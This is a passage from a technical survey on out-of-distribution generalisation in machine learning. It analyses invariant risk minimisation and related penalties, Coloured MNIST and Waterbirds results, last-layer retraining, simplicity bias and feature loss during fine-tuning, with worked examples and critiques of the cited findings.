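Stronger assumptions about how the data arise can restore a guarantee for non-linear featurisers. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) first train a generative model that uses the label and the domain to recover the hidden variables behind each input. They then test which of these variables are direct causes of the label. The test relies on the fact that two causes become more dependent on each other once the label is known. For example, if either of two faults can stop a machine, ruling out one fault in a stopped machine makes the other more likely. Finally, they train a classifier on the causes alone.

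With unlimited data, this procedure provably recovers the hidden variables, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, and yields a predictor that is optimal in unseen domains. The proof requires that the same reversible process turns hidden variables into inputs in every domain, that nothing outside the model influences several of its variables at once, and that the hidden variables follow a flexible but specific family of distributions.

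The data must still vary, but different labels can now provide some of the variation. If the family has k parameters, the theorem requires k + 1 suitably different combinations of label and domain. Ten hidden variables have at least 20 parameters, so they need at least 21 combinations. That requires at least eleven domains with two classes, but a minimum of only three with ten classes.

The first experiment only weakly supports the method. It uses the earlier chain from X₁ to Y to X₂, but with no noise in Y and with far more noise in X₂ in the test domain than in training. When a random neural network turned X₁ and X₂ into the observed input, the new method had a mean squared error of 28.2 in the test domain, compared with 149.6 for IRM and 220.8 for ERM. But Y has a variance of 1, so always predicting zero would have given an error of 1. When the input was a linear mixture, ERM and IRM had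 errors of 0.00, while the new method had an error of 1.01, no better than predicting zero.

Another way to reduce the number of domains needed is to train on pairs of inputs that differ only in spurious content, such as the same cow in front of two backgrounds, and require the featuriser to give both inputs the same output. In the example with greenness and brightness, a pair that differs only in greenness forces the weight on greenness to zero, and a pair that differs only in brightness does the same for brightness. Both pairs can come from a single domain. A linear featuriser with 100 spurious dimensions would need 100 pairs that differ in independent directions, whereas IRM would need at least 101 domains. Editing a photograph is also much easier than adding a hospital.

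Pairs also help when the invariant features are fully informative, because they constrain the featuriser even if the classifier already makes no mistakes. If the featuriser is non-linear, however, the pairs constrain its outputs only on the inputs they contain, so it could still behave differently on inputs far from those. Building the pairs also requires knowing which content is spurious. For example, if replacing the background also cuts off the cow's horns, the featuriser will learn to ignore horns.

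## What does an invariance penalty do to features during training?

An invariance penalty mostly changes how much a network relies on features it has already learned. A strong penalty applied from the first step of training can stop the network from learning any features. A penalty added after ordinary training can reduce the network's reliance on a shortcut, but it sometimes weakens useful features too.

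### Nine methods on Coloured MNIST

Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on Coloured MNIST with nine methods, including IRMv1, V-REx, IGA, Fish and Fishr. Before applying each method, they trained the network with ERM for between 0 and 250 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They tried five penalty weights, and chose the weight and the stopping point by looking at test accuracy, which flatters every method. Even so, all nine failed from a random start. These are the test accuracies for six of them, in per cent:

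| Method | Random start | After ERM pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling (penalises large outputs) | 49.8 | 65.5 |
| CLOvE (penalises poor calibration in any domain) | 43.9 | 63.7 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a network trained without the colour signal reached 72.1%. Pre-training helped every method in the table except IGA, but the results depended heavily on how long it lasted. Too many epochs could lower accuracy by more than 20%, and a developer without test labels would not know when to stop.

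The 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for IRM is consistent with the failures from a random start. Zhang and colleagues point out that most researchers keep the penalty weak early in training, which has much the same effect as pre-training with ERM.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from the desired solution, a network trained on images without the colour signal, and continued training it on Coloured MNIST with each method's largest penalty weight. Under the six methods in the table, test accuracy moved away from its starting value as the network began to use colour. They left out Fish, which had failed to learn the task, and two methods whose accuracy fell too quickly. They conclude that these penalties are too strong to optimise reliably but too weak to enforce invariance.

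### Why the starting point matters

The worked example for IRM helps to explain both results. If a model predicts d times the digit class plus c times the colour, its IRMv1 penalty over the two training domains is

2 × (average derivative)² + 0.08 c²(1 − d)².

The average derivative is zero when the model's overall confidence is right, but also when the model outputs nothing.

A strong penalty therefore traps a network that starts near zero. With λ = 1,000, the smallest penalty weight Zhang and colleagues tried for most methods, a model that uses only the digit gets stuck at d = 0.0005 instead of reaching 0.5. An output that small could still have the right sign, but random weights elsewhere in a real network would easily overwhelm it.

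ERM moves the model past this obstacle and ends at d = 0.29 and c = 0.60, where the overall confidence is right and only the second term of the penalty remains. That term falls as d rises and c falls. From there, the model can reach the digit rule, d = 0.5 and c = 0, along a path where the first term stays at zero and the second keeps falling.

The same example gives reason to doubt that the penalty's weakness fully explains the drift back to colour. Starting from the digit rule, the ordinary loss pulls c upwards until the penalty balances it, at about c = 52/λ. That is 0.05 for λ = 1,000 but only 0.0005 for λ = 100,000, the largest weight in the search. With unlimited data, IRMv1 should therefore have kept the network almost exactly at the digit rule. But a real network can memorise training images, which lowers the penalty on those images without making the predictions invariant in general.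 It may also find a predictor that uses colour and still satisfies the constraint, like those that Kamath and colleagues found.

A weak penalty is a more serious problem when the training domains are very similar. The penalty can then stay small while the model uses spurious features, as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) points out. In the worked example, the factor 0.08 is proportional to the square of the difference between the domains. If colour matched the label 84.5% and 85.5% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, the factor would be 0.0008, and λ would have to be a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

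### Combining the loss and the penalty

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) traces these difficulties to the conflict between the ordinary loss and the penalty. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model improves one of the two without worsening the other. Minimising the loss plus λ times the penalty, with a fixed λ, can miss some of these models. Suppose there are three:

| Model | Loss | Penalty |
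|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

Model B is on the Pareto front and may be the best compromise, but no fixed λ selects it, because it beats A only if λ is above 1.5 and beats C only if λ is below 0.67.

A simplified penalty can also remove the invariant model from the Pareto front. In the altered Coloured MNIST of Kamath and colleagues, a predictor that uses colour has zero IRMv1 penalty and a lower training loss than the digit rule, so the digit rule is off the front and no choice of λ can recover it. To address this, *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes optimising several invariance objectives together and adjusting the balance between them during training. Adding V-REx's penalty would help in this example because the digit rule has the same loss in both training domains, while the loss of the predictor that uses colour differs between them.

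### What ordinary training learns first

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove how training changes features in a simplified version of Coloured MNIST. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a patch of random noise and a patch that carries the signal:

x₁ = y·A·v₁ + y·B·v₂.

The perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ represent the invariant and the spurious feature. A is −1 with probability α and +1 otherwise, so α is how often the invariant feature points to the wrong label. This probability is the same in every domain. B is defined the same way for the spurious feature, with a probability β that varies between domains. Coloured MNIST corresponds to α = 0.25, with β = 0.2 in one training domain and 0.1 in the other.

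The network has two layers, and only the first is trained. Several of the results assume a linear activation, which makes the network a linear function of its input.

Under that assumption, and with enough data, ERM learns both features. If the spurious feature is more reliable than the invariant feature in training, it grows faster at every step. This may explain why a network can encode the digit class and still fail in the test domain.

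In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) studies logistic regression with a penalty on large weights and two features, one invariant and one a shortcut, that are each +1 or −1. When the features disagree, the prediction follows the one with the larger weight. Li proves that the shortcut has the larger weight once its average correlation with the label in training exceeds that of the invariant feature. In Coloured MNIST, the correlations are 0.7 for colour and 0.5 for the digit, so ERM follows colour.

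If a developer chooses between the colour rule and the digit rule by training error, Li's bound implies that just 1,000 images are enough for them to choose the colour rule with a probability of at least 99.3%. If the invariant feature matches the label perfectly, the shortcut still gets some weight but never enough to change a prediction.

### What the penalty does to those features

Chen and colleagues also prove that a network trained from a random start with a heavy IRMv1 penalty learns almost nothing of either feature. The penalty falls nearly to zero, but only because the network's output does too. The result holds for any number of training domains E, provided the penalty weight λ is at least 1/(σ₀E^{3/2}), where σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights. With two domains and σ₀ = 0.001, that minimum is about 350.

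After ERM pre-training, the effect of an IRMv1 step depends on how well the network has learned each feature. If ERM has converged and both features are well developed, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one. If the network has learned the spurious feature but barely any of the invariant one, the next step weakens the invariant feature further. Both results assume a linear activation and describe a single step after pre-training, so they do not show which features the network has at the end of training.

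The worked example confirms the result for good pre-training but not the one for poor pre-training. The table gives the direction of the first step with λ = 10 and squared loss.

| State after pre-training | Digit weight | Colour weight | Effect on digit | Effect on colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM has converged | 0.29 | 0.60 | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Digit barely learned, colour partly learned | 0.01 | 0.30 | Weakens | Weakens |
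| Digit barely learned, colour fully fitted | 0.01 | 0.70 | Strengthens | Weakens |

The last row is a counterexample to the result as Chen and colleagues state it, and there is also a counterexample with their logistic loss. In the middle row, the predictions are underconfident in both domains, and the penalty falls fastest when the output moves back towards zero, which weakens both features. In the last row, the overall confidence is already right, so the penalty acts only on the disagreement between domains, and using the digit more reduces that disagreement. Poor pre-training can therefore harm the invariant feature, but a low digit weight alone does not determine whether it will.

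Chen and colleagues conclude that invariance methods rarely learn new features. Their own results on Coloured MNIST are mixed. They applied several methods to an ERM network, either freezing the featuriser or letting it change, and measured test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Featuriser frozen | Featuriser free to change |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 59.8 | 67.3 |
| V-REx | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| Fishr | 67.7 | 69.4 |
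| CLOvE | 65.8 | 58.7 |
| IGA | 62.4 | 51.2 |

If these methods only reweighted existing features, freezing the featuriser should have made little difference. For the first three methods, further training seems to have improved the features, perhaps by making the digit class easier to predict with a linear classifier. For CLOvE and IGA, it seems to have made the features worse.

Zhang and colleagues found that too much pre-training hurts, which the theory also does not predict. Memorisation is a likely reason. Once a network fits nearly every training image, its loss hardly differs between domains, so there is little difference left to penalise. Chen and colleagues themselves stopped ERM early on the original Coloured MNIST to prevent overfitting.

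### Which features disappear first

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* analyses how the features left at the end of training depend on the penalty's strength. It borrows from Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. Its main result is that some penalties remove a feature completely once they reach a finite strength, while others only shrink it.

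In the simplest model, the prediction is w·θ times a single feature, where w belongs to the featuriser and θ to the classifier. When both weights are small, using the feature changes the training objective by approximately

−a·wθ + ½(m + λg)w² + ½mθ².

Here a is the feature's correlation with the label, m is the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), and g is the feature's sensitivity to the domain. For a given product wθ, the cheapest combination of weights costs √(m(m + λg)) per unit. The feature survives only if a is larger than this, so it vanishes at

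λ = (a²/m − m)/g.

For example, when m = 0.1, a shortcut with a = 0.7 and g = 1 vanishes at λ = 4.8, while a stable feature with a = 0.5 and g = 0.1 lasts until λ = 24. A third feature, with a = 0.5 and g = 1, is as useful as the stable one but varies more between domains. It vanishes at λ = 2.4, before the shortcut does.

The next table shows how the size of wθ changes for these features as λ grows, assuming each feature has variance 1. The shrinking penalty acts on the square of wθ instead of the square of w.

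| λ | Deleting: shortcut | Deleting: stable | Deleting: domain-sensitive | Shrinking: shortcut | Shrinking: stable | Shrinking: domain-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

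With the deleting penalty, any λ between 4.8 and 24 removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, but every λ that removes the shortcut also removes the domain-sensitive feature. The X-ray shadow in the first hospital example has this problem under a penalty that compares P(Z), but not under IRM, where its sensitivity would be zero.

The formula also suggests why a penalty strength that works in one experiment may fail in another. With a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the shortcut would remain until λ reached 49.

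### Predictions for particular methods

An invariance penalty removes a feature entirely if, as the feature's weight approaches zero, the penalty shrinks no faster than the benefit of using the feature. CORAL illustrates this. Halving the featuriser's weight w halves the difference between the domains' means, so a penalty on the squared difference falls to a quarter. The covariances depend on w², so a penalty on their squared difference falls to a sixteenth. Near zero, the covariance penalty is negligible compared with the benefit, so it leaves a small amount of the shortcut in place.

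*From Objectives to What Models Learn* derives these predictions for a growing penalty:

| Method | Predicted effect on the shortcut |
|---|---|
| CORAL on means and covariances, MMD on means, IGA | Disappears at a finite strength |
| CORAL on covariances only, V-REx, Fishr | Shrinks gradually but remains at any finite strength |
| IRM | May shrink unevenly, with sharp drops at high strengths |
| GroupDRO | Shrinks at low strengths, then may level off above zero |
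| DANN | May follow an unstable path that varies between random seeds |
| Fish | May shrink at low strengths, but training becomes unstable at high ones |

GroupDRO levels off because the shortcut can still be useful in the worst training domain, as colour is in Coloured MNIST. IRM's path is uneven because its penalty on a single feature rises and then falls as the feature's weight grows towards its best value. The prediction for V-REx assumes that a model ignoring its input has the same loss in every domain.

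Experiments with the simple model and ReLU networks of up to three hidden layers broadly matched these predictions, although the transitions occurred at different strengths. The formulas are exact only for the one-feature model with squared loss. For other networks, they are approximations near the point where a feature vanishes.

Training also slows down near the critical strength, because the feature's benefit and the penalty almost cancel. The number of steps needed to settle is roughly inversely proportional to the distance from that strength. A developer who stops training early could therefore mistake a feature that is slowly disappearing for one that the penalty has only shrunk.

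Penalizing features one at a time can destroy useful combinations of them. Suppose a change of domain raises one measurement and lowers another by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change. In an experiment of this kind, a penalty on each feature separately suppressed the shortcut but also destroyed the sum. A penalty that took the combination into account kept the sum and improved performance in the new domain. However, that penalty used each feature's true sensitivity to the domain, which a developer cannot uniquely recover from a few training domains without further assumptions. None of the existing methods in the comparison consistently kept the sum while removing the shortcut.

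### Small samples make stable features look unstable

A stable feature has the same average in every domain, but its sample averages still differ by chance. A penalty calculated from samples treats these differences as real. In the experiments for *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, the stable feature had a true sensitivity of zero under mean matching. Its estimated sensitivity averaged 0.0286 with 256 samples per domain and 0.0005 with 8,192.

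Accordingly, the penalties damaged the stable feature at lower strengths when the samples were smaller. For a feature with a = 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.2, as in those experiments, the formula gives a critical strength of about 37 with 256 samples and about 2,000 with 8,192. More data widens the range of strengths that remove the shortcut without removing the stable feature.

A test on MNIST supports the same conclusion. The shortcut was a bright marker in the corner of the image, which predicted the label in training but had the opposite relationship with it in the test domains. The test measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

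In one version, all four training domains contained the same digit images and differed only in their markers. ERM had an AUC of 0.215 in the test domains, while V-REx, Fishr and MMD on means each reached about 0.73 at suitable penalty strengths. These three methods almost eliminated the response to the marker and recognised digits about as well as ERM did. In a second version, each domain had different images and a quarter as many. V-REx at a strength of 1,000 then cut the response to the marker to 9% of ERM's, but its AUC in the test domains was only 0.545. The two versions differ both in the number of images per domain and in whether the domains share images, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

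*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares IRM with a model trained on greyscale images. IRM trailed the greyscale model by 10 percentage points with 500 training examples, and by less with 2,000.

### Over-invariance

A penalty may also remove invariant features that seem redundant in training but would be useful elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this over-invariance. Let Z be the full set of invariant features and O a subset of it. O is over-invariant if

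E[Y|O] = E[Y|Z] in training, but E[Y|O] ≠ E[Y|Z] in the new domain.

The earlier example of a blood marker that matters only where X-rays are blurred fits this description. Training accuracy cannot reveal the loss. The definition does not require a penalty, so an ordinary ERM model could have the same problem.

To look for over-invariance, Wang and colleagues built a dataset with eight invariant and eight spurious input dimensions. Each invariant dimension averages +10 for one label and −10 for the other, with a standard deviation of 5, 3, 1 or 0.1. The spurious dimensions indicate the correct label 70% of the time in training and 30% in the test domain. They trained networks with IRMv1 and V-REx and measured how strongly the featuriser responded to each group of invariant dimensions when all other inputs were zero. The responses varied considerably, which they take as evidence that the penalties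 neglect some invariant features.

This experiment does not establish over-invariance because it has no ERM network for comparison. ERM would probably favour some dimensions too, because the best linear classifier weights these dimensions in inverse proportion to their variance. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 2,500 times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 5.

Wang and colleagues also describe the high-variance dimensions as more important, although these are less informative. On its own, a dimension with a standard deviation of 5 predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 practically always does. The invariant dimensions have the same relation to the label in the training and test domains. Any subset that matches the full set in training therefore also matches it in the test domain, so nothing in this dataset can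 meet their definition.

They also examined graph networks that highlight the part of a graph behind each prediction. The networks often highlighted only a piece of the true invariant part, or one of several such parts. This is closer to the definition, but again there is no ERM comparison to show that the penalty was responsible.

Their Coloured MNIST results provide better evidence that a penalty can weaken a useful feature, because they include ERM. After training on coloured images, the networks had these accuracies, in per cent:

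| Method | Coloured test images | Greyscale images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.2 | 70.7 |
| IRM | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| V-REx | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| Fishr | 69.2 | 70.4 |

The ERM network recognised greyscale digits better than the IRM network, even though the ERM network relied on colour when it was available. IRM's deficit of 4 points looks larger than chance variation over five runs. The deficit for V-REx is less certain, and there is no clear deficit for Fishr.

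### A contrastive remedy

DivIL, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a term that encourages the network to keep more detail:

prediction loss + λ × invariance penalty + β × contrastive loss.

The contrastive loss compares features of altered copies of the inputs, for example with some pixels missing. It pulls the features of two copies of the same input together and pushes the features of different inputs apart, so the features must keep enough detail to tell inputs apart. (The printed formula lacks the minus signs needed for this pull and push.) The method also sets a fixed share of the feature dimensions to zero when it computes this loss, to make the features more diverse.

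On Coloured MNIST, accuracy in the test domain rose from 65.3% to 66.4% for IRM, from 67.1% to 67.5% for V-REx and from 69.2% to 69.3% for Fishr. These gains were all within the variation between runs.

DivIL scored higher than CIGA, the invariance method it builds on, on each of eight graph datasets. On the six drug-discovery datasets, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues write that DivIL generalises better than all the baselines, but another method beat it on two of the eight datasets. The largest gain, from 41.4% to 46.3%, was on a graph version of Coloured MNIST, where both scores are below the 50% that guessing would give.

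The language experiments are the most useful for judging the explanation because they test each term separately. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The training sentences were image captions, and the test set that differed most from them included letters and face-to-face conversations.

| Training | Accuracy on the most distant test set |
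|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% |
| Invariance term only | 56.6% |
| Contrastive term only | 57.1% |
| Both terms | 59.2% |

The contrastive term added 2.4 points without an invariance term and 2.6 points with one, so contrastive training probably improves the features whether or not there is an invariance term. If it mainly repaired damage from the invariance term, it should have helped much less when that term was absent.

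## Does ordinary training already learn the features that are needed?

Ordinary training often does learn the features that are needed. Many networks that fail under distribution shift have features that would have worked, but their classifier gives too much weight to a shortcut. For example, the ERM network that relied on colour in Coloured MNIST could still recognise greyscale digits. This is consistent with the proof that ERM learns both kinds of feature in a simplified version of that dataset. However, much of the evidence comes from networks pre-trained on a large image collection, and it is weaker for networks that start from random weights.

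### Replacing only the classifier

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea with a form of last-layer retraining that they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary data, including the shortcut.
2. Freeze the featuriser and discard the classifier.
3. Take held-out examples with known spurious attributes, and keep equal numbers of each combination of label and attribute. For Waterbirds, that means as many water birds on land as on water.
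4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of these examples, with a penalty that drops unhelpful features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

They tested it on Waterbirds and on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up just 1% of the training data. The networks had pre-training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

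| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| ERM with a retrained last layer | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Retraining one layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, about as much as GroupDRO did. Average accuracy fell because it weights groups by their share of the training data, and the shortcut works for most of that data. Retraining needs the spurious attribute only for the held-out images, while GroupDRO needs it for every training image. However, retraining fits the classifier to the held-out set, which GroupDRO uses only for tuning.

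Another experiment removed the shortcut by replacing the background in the test images with plain grey. A network whose training backgrounds always matched the bird scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% with the grey background. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

### Do special training methods improve the features?

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of networks from several training methods on six image and text datasets. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% before retraining, compared with 68.8% for ERM. After retraining, ERM was slightly ahead, at 91.1% to 90.0%. No specialized method's features beat ERM's by more than one or two points on any dataset.

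Strong weight decay also mainly affected the classifier. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it.

These comparisons covered GroupDRO and methods that reweight groups or classes, but not invariance penalties, which may change the features more. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 did better when it could change the featuriser.

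Pre-training also explains much of the success on Waterbirds. A network pre-trained on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group with only a new last layer, and fine-tuning the network (training it further on Waterbirds) raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network, whose pre-training data included many of the same bird species, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On the other image datasets, fine-tuning improved the features of every network they tried.

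### Finding the right classifier for an unseen domain

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked the same question about domain generalisation. They fine-tuned a network with ERM on the training domains, froze its features and fitted a linear classifier to labelled data from the training and test domains together. They call this "cheating" because domain generalisation forbids any use of the test domain, although they measured accuracy on separate images. The classifier beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a whole network trained with the same access to the test domain, though it trailed by about 5 points in a few domains. Pre-trained features without the ERM fine-tuning did not give reliably good results, so the fine-tuning had helped.

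Their own method, domain-adjusted regression (DARE), looks for a good classifier without test data. If x is a vector of frozen features, with mean μₑ and covariance matrix Cₑ in domain e, DARE solves

minimise Σₑ average of ℓ(βᵀCₑ^(−1/2)x, y) over β,
subject to: in every training domain, the input βᵀCₑ^(−1/2)μₑ gives all classes equal probability.

Multiplying by Cₑ^(−1/2), a step called whitening, gives every feature a variance of 1 and removes correlations between them. Suppose the scanner in hospital B doubles the value of a feature, so a 6 in B corresponds to a 3 in A. IRM would reject the feature, but whitening puts both hospitals on the same scale, so one classifier works for both. For a new hospital, DARE uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. If unlabelled scans are available, it can use the new hospital's own covariance.

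The constraint stops the classifier from using directions in which the domain averages differ, because the average in a new domain is unknown. It can discard a good feature. In the first hospital example, a shadow is more common in A than in B, so the exact constraint rules it out even though it means the same thing in both.

DARE has the lowest possible worst-case error under a linear model that limits how far a new domain can vary in directions that were stable in training. The experiments used a softer penalty in place of the exact constraint. Averaged over the test domains of each dataset, the accuracy of different classifiers on the same ERM features was, in per cent:

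| Dataset | ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 66.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 40.1 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues write that DARE consistently matched or beat earlier methods, but it scored 62.5% on one VLCS domain, where ERM scored 66.1%. Its gains are far smaller than those from using labelled test data. A good classifier exists for these features, but it cannot be identified from the training domains. Whitening may still be useful more widely, since *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a benefit for linear classifiers on frozen features.

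### What retraining cannot show

Retraining shows that a linear classifier can read out a feature, but not that a model would use it without data that break the spurious correlation. On Coloured MNIST, a new classifier fitted to the original training images would rely on colour again.

Last-layer retraining does not always need held-out data that is balanced by group. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, found that retraining can work well without group labels, and that in some cases balancing the classes explains a large part of the gain. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* (2025) found that retraining can help even when the held-out set is an imbalanced part of the training data. The paper tested whether retraining helps by reversing neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink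 towards a single point late in training, but its experiments did not support this explanation. An imbalanced set can still contain exceptions to the shortcut, so these results do not mean that retraining works without such exceptions.

A retrained classifier may also keep some shortcuts. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the task was to recognise malignant skin lesions, and the shortcut was a patch in some images. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell so much that overall accuracy dropped slightly.

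A high score can still mislead if the new classifier relies on something correlated with the feature being tested. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that seems to detect grammatical categories in a language model's features but actually recognises individual words. Balancing the data removes only the correlations that researchers thought to balance.

### When an easy feature blocks a harder one

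Ordinary training sometimes fails to learn a useful feature at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard architectures learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images did not affect their predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were not too hard to learn, since one of these architectures reached 95.4% accuracy on them alone.

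This simplicity bias can persist even when the simple feature is less accurate. In a synthetic dataset, one simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and many complex ones each allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they could learn the complex ones when the simple one was absent.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the image test on networks without pre-training, then retrained the last layer as a new classifier. When the digit always matched the label in training, the original classifier scored 0% on images whose halves disagreed. The new classifier still reached high accuracy if the other half showed a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit was wrong in just 1% of training images, the new classifier came close to the best possible accuracy in all three cases. A few exceptions can therefore be enough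 for ERM to learn the harder feature, even if the original classifier makes little use of it.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an explanation for why a network that learns a shortcut may learn little else. With cross-entropy loss, an example's influence on training is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. With two classes, this probability starts at 50%. Once a shortcut has reduced it to 1%, the example contributes only a fiftieth as much, which leaves little signal for learning other features. The paper proves that, in a linearised network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

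The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with

(λ/2)‖ŷ‖²,

where ŷ contains the model's outputs before they become probabilities. The penalty discourages extreme confidence, so examples that the shortcut already explains keep contributing to training. On Coloured MNIST it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without domain labels, but with hyperparameters chosen on the test domain. The network had not discarded colour: on images that contained only colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as ERM. Since ERM networks can also recognise the digits, the penalty probably helped here mainly by giving the digit more weight.

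Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly artificial data. They prove that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that standard gradient training learns the shortcut first when the useful feature is whether two inputs agree, so that neither input is informative alone.

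### Irrelevant features that training adds

Networks can also learn features that do not predict the label at all. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trace this to how neurons respond to different classes. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, and an example changes the neuron's weights only if the neuron is active.

Suppose a neuron is active for every cow and no camel, the two animals are equally common, and brightness averages 0.5 for both. The cow images increase the neuron's weight on brightness in proportion to ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The camel images would decrease it by the same amount, but the neuron is inactive for them, so it learns brightness along with the shape of a cow. In a linear network, the two effects cancel.

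If brightness is negative in a new domain, it can push the neuron's input below zero. The neuron then outputs zero, and no new classifier can recover the information about shape from it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can fail this way even when the useful features predict the label perfectly and training uses weight decay. Their model assumes an extreme shift, in which every irrelevant feature changes sign.

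They also trained new networks on one dataset to reproduce the features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then fitted linear classifiers to the original and the copied features. The two did about equally well on familiar data. Under distribution shift, the copies closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP on ImageNet-based tests, and less on iWildCam and DomainNet. Training a network to reproduce good features was therefore not enough to make its own features transfer equally well. But the classifiers were fitted without data from the new domains, so a better classifier might still have been able to use the copied features.

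### Losing features during fine-tuning

A pre-trained network may already have the right features and lose them during fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that this can happen in linear networks when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. Gradient steps change the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The classifier adapts to the changed features and may no longer fit the unchanged ones, which matter in the new domain. Training only the classifier gives better OOD accuracy than fine-tuning the whole network, but lower in-distribution accuracy. Training the classifier first and then the whole network reduces this tradeoff.

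Zhao, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization*, suspect that fine-tuning also suppresses features that are of little use in the training domains. They replaced supervised pre-training with a method that should capture more variation within each class because it uses no labels. After fine-tuning, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 1.2 points lower than with supervised pre-training. Suppression could explain the drop, but the two kinds of pre-training may differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

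Their theory shows when keeping such a "silent" feature improves accuracy in the new domain. Suppose the dominant feature has a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class, the silent one has a mean of +0.5 or −0.5, and both have variance 1. The dominant feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy in the new domain. Using both gives 91.0% if the silent feature's mean doubles there, but 74.9% if its relation to the label reverses.

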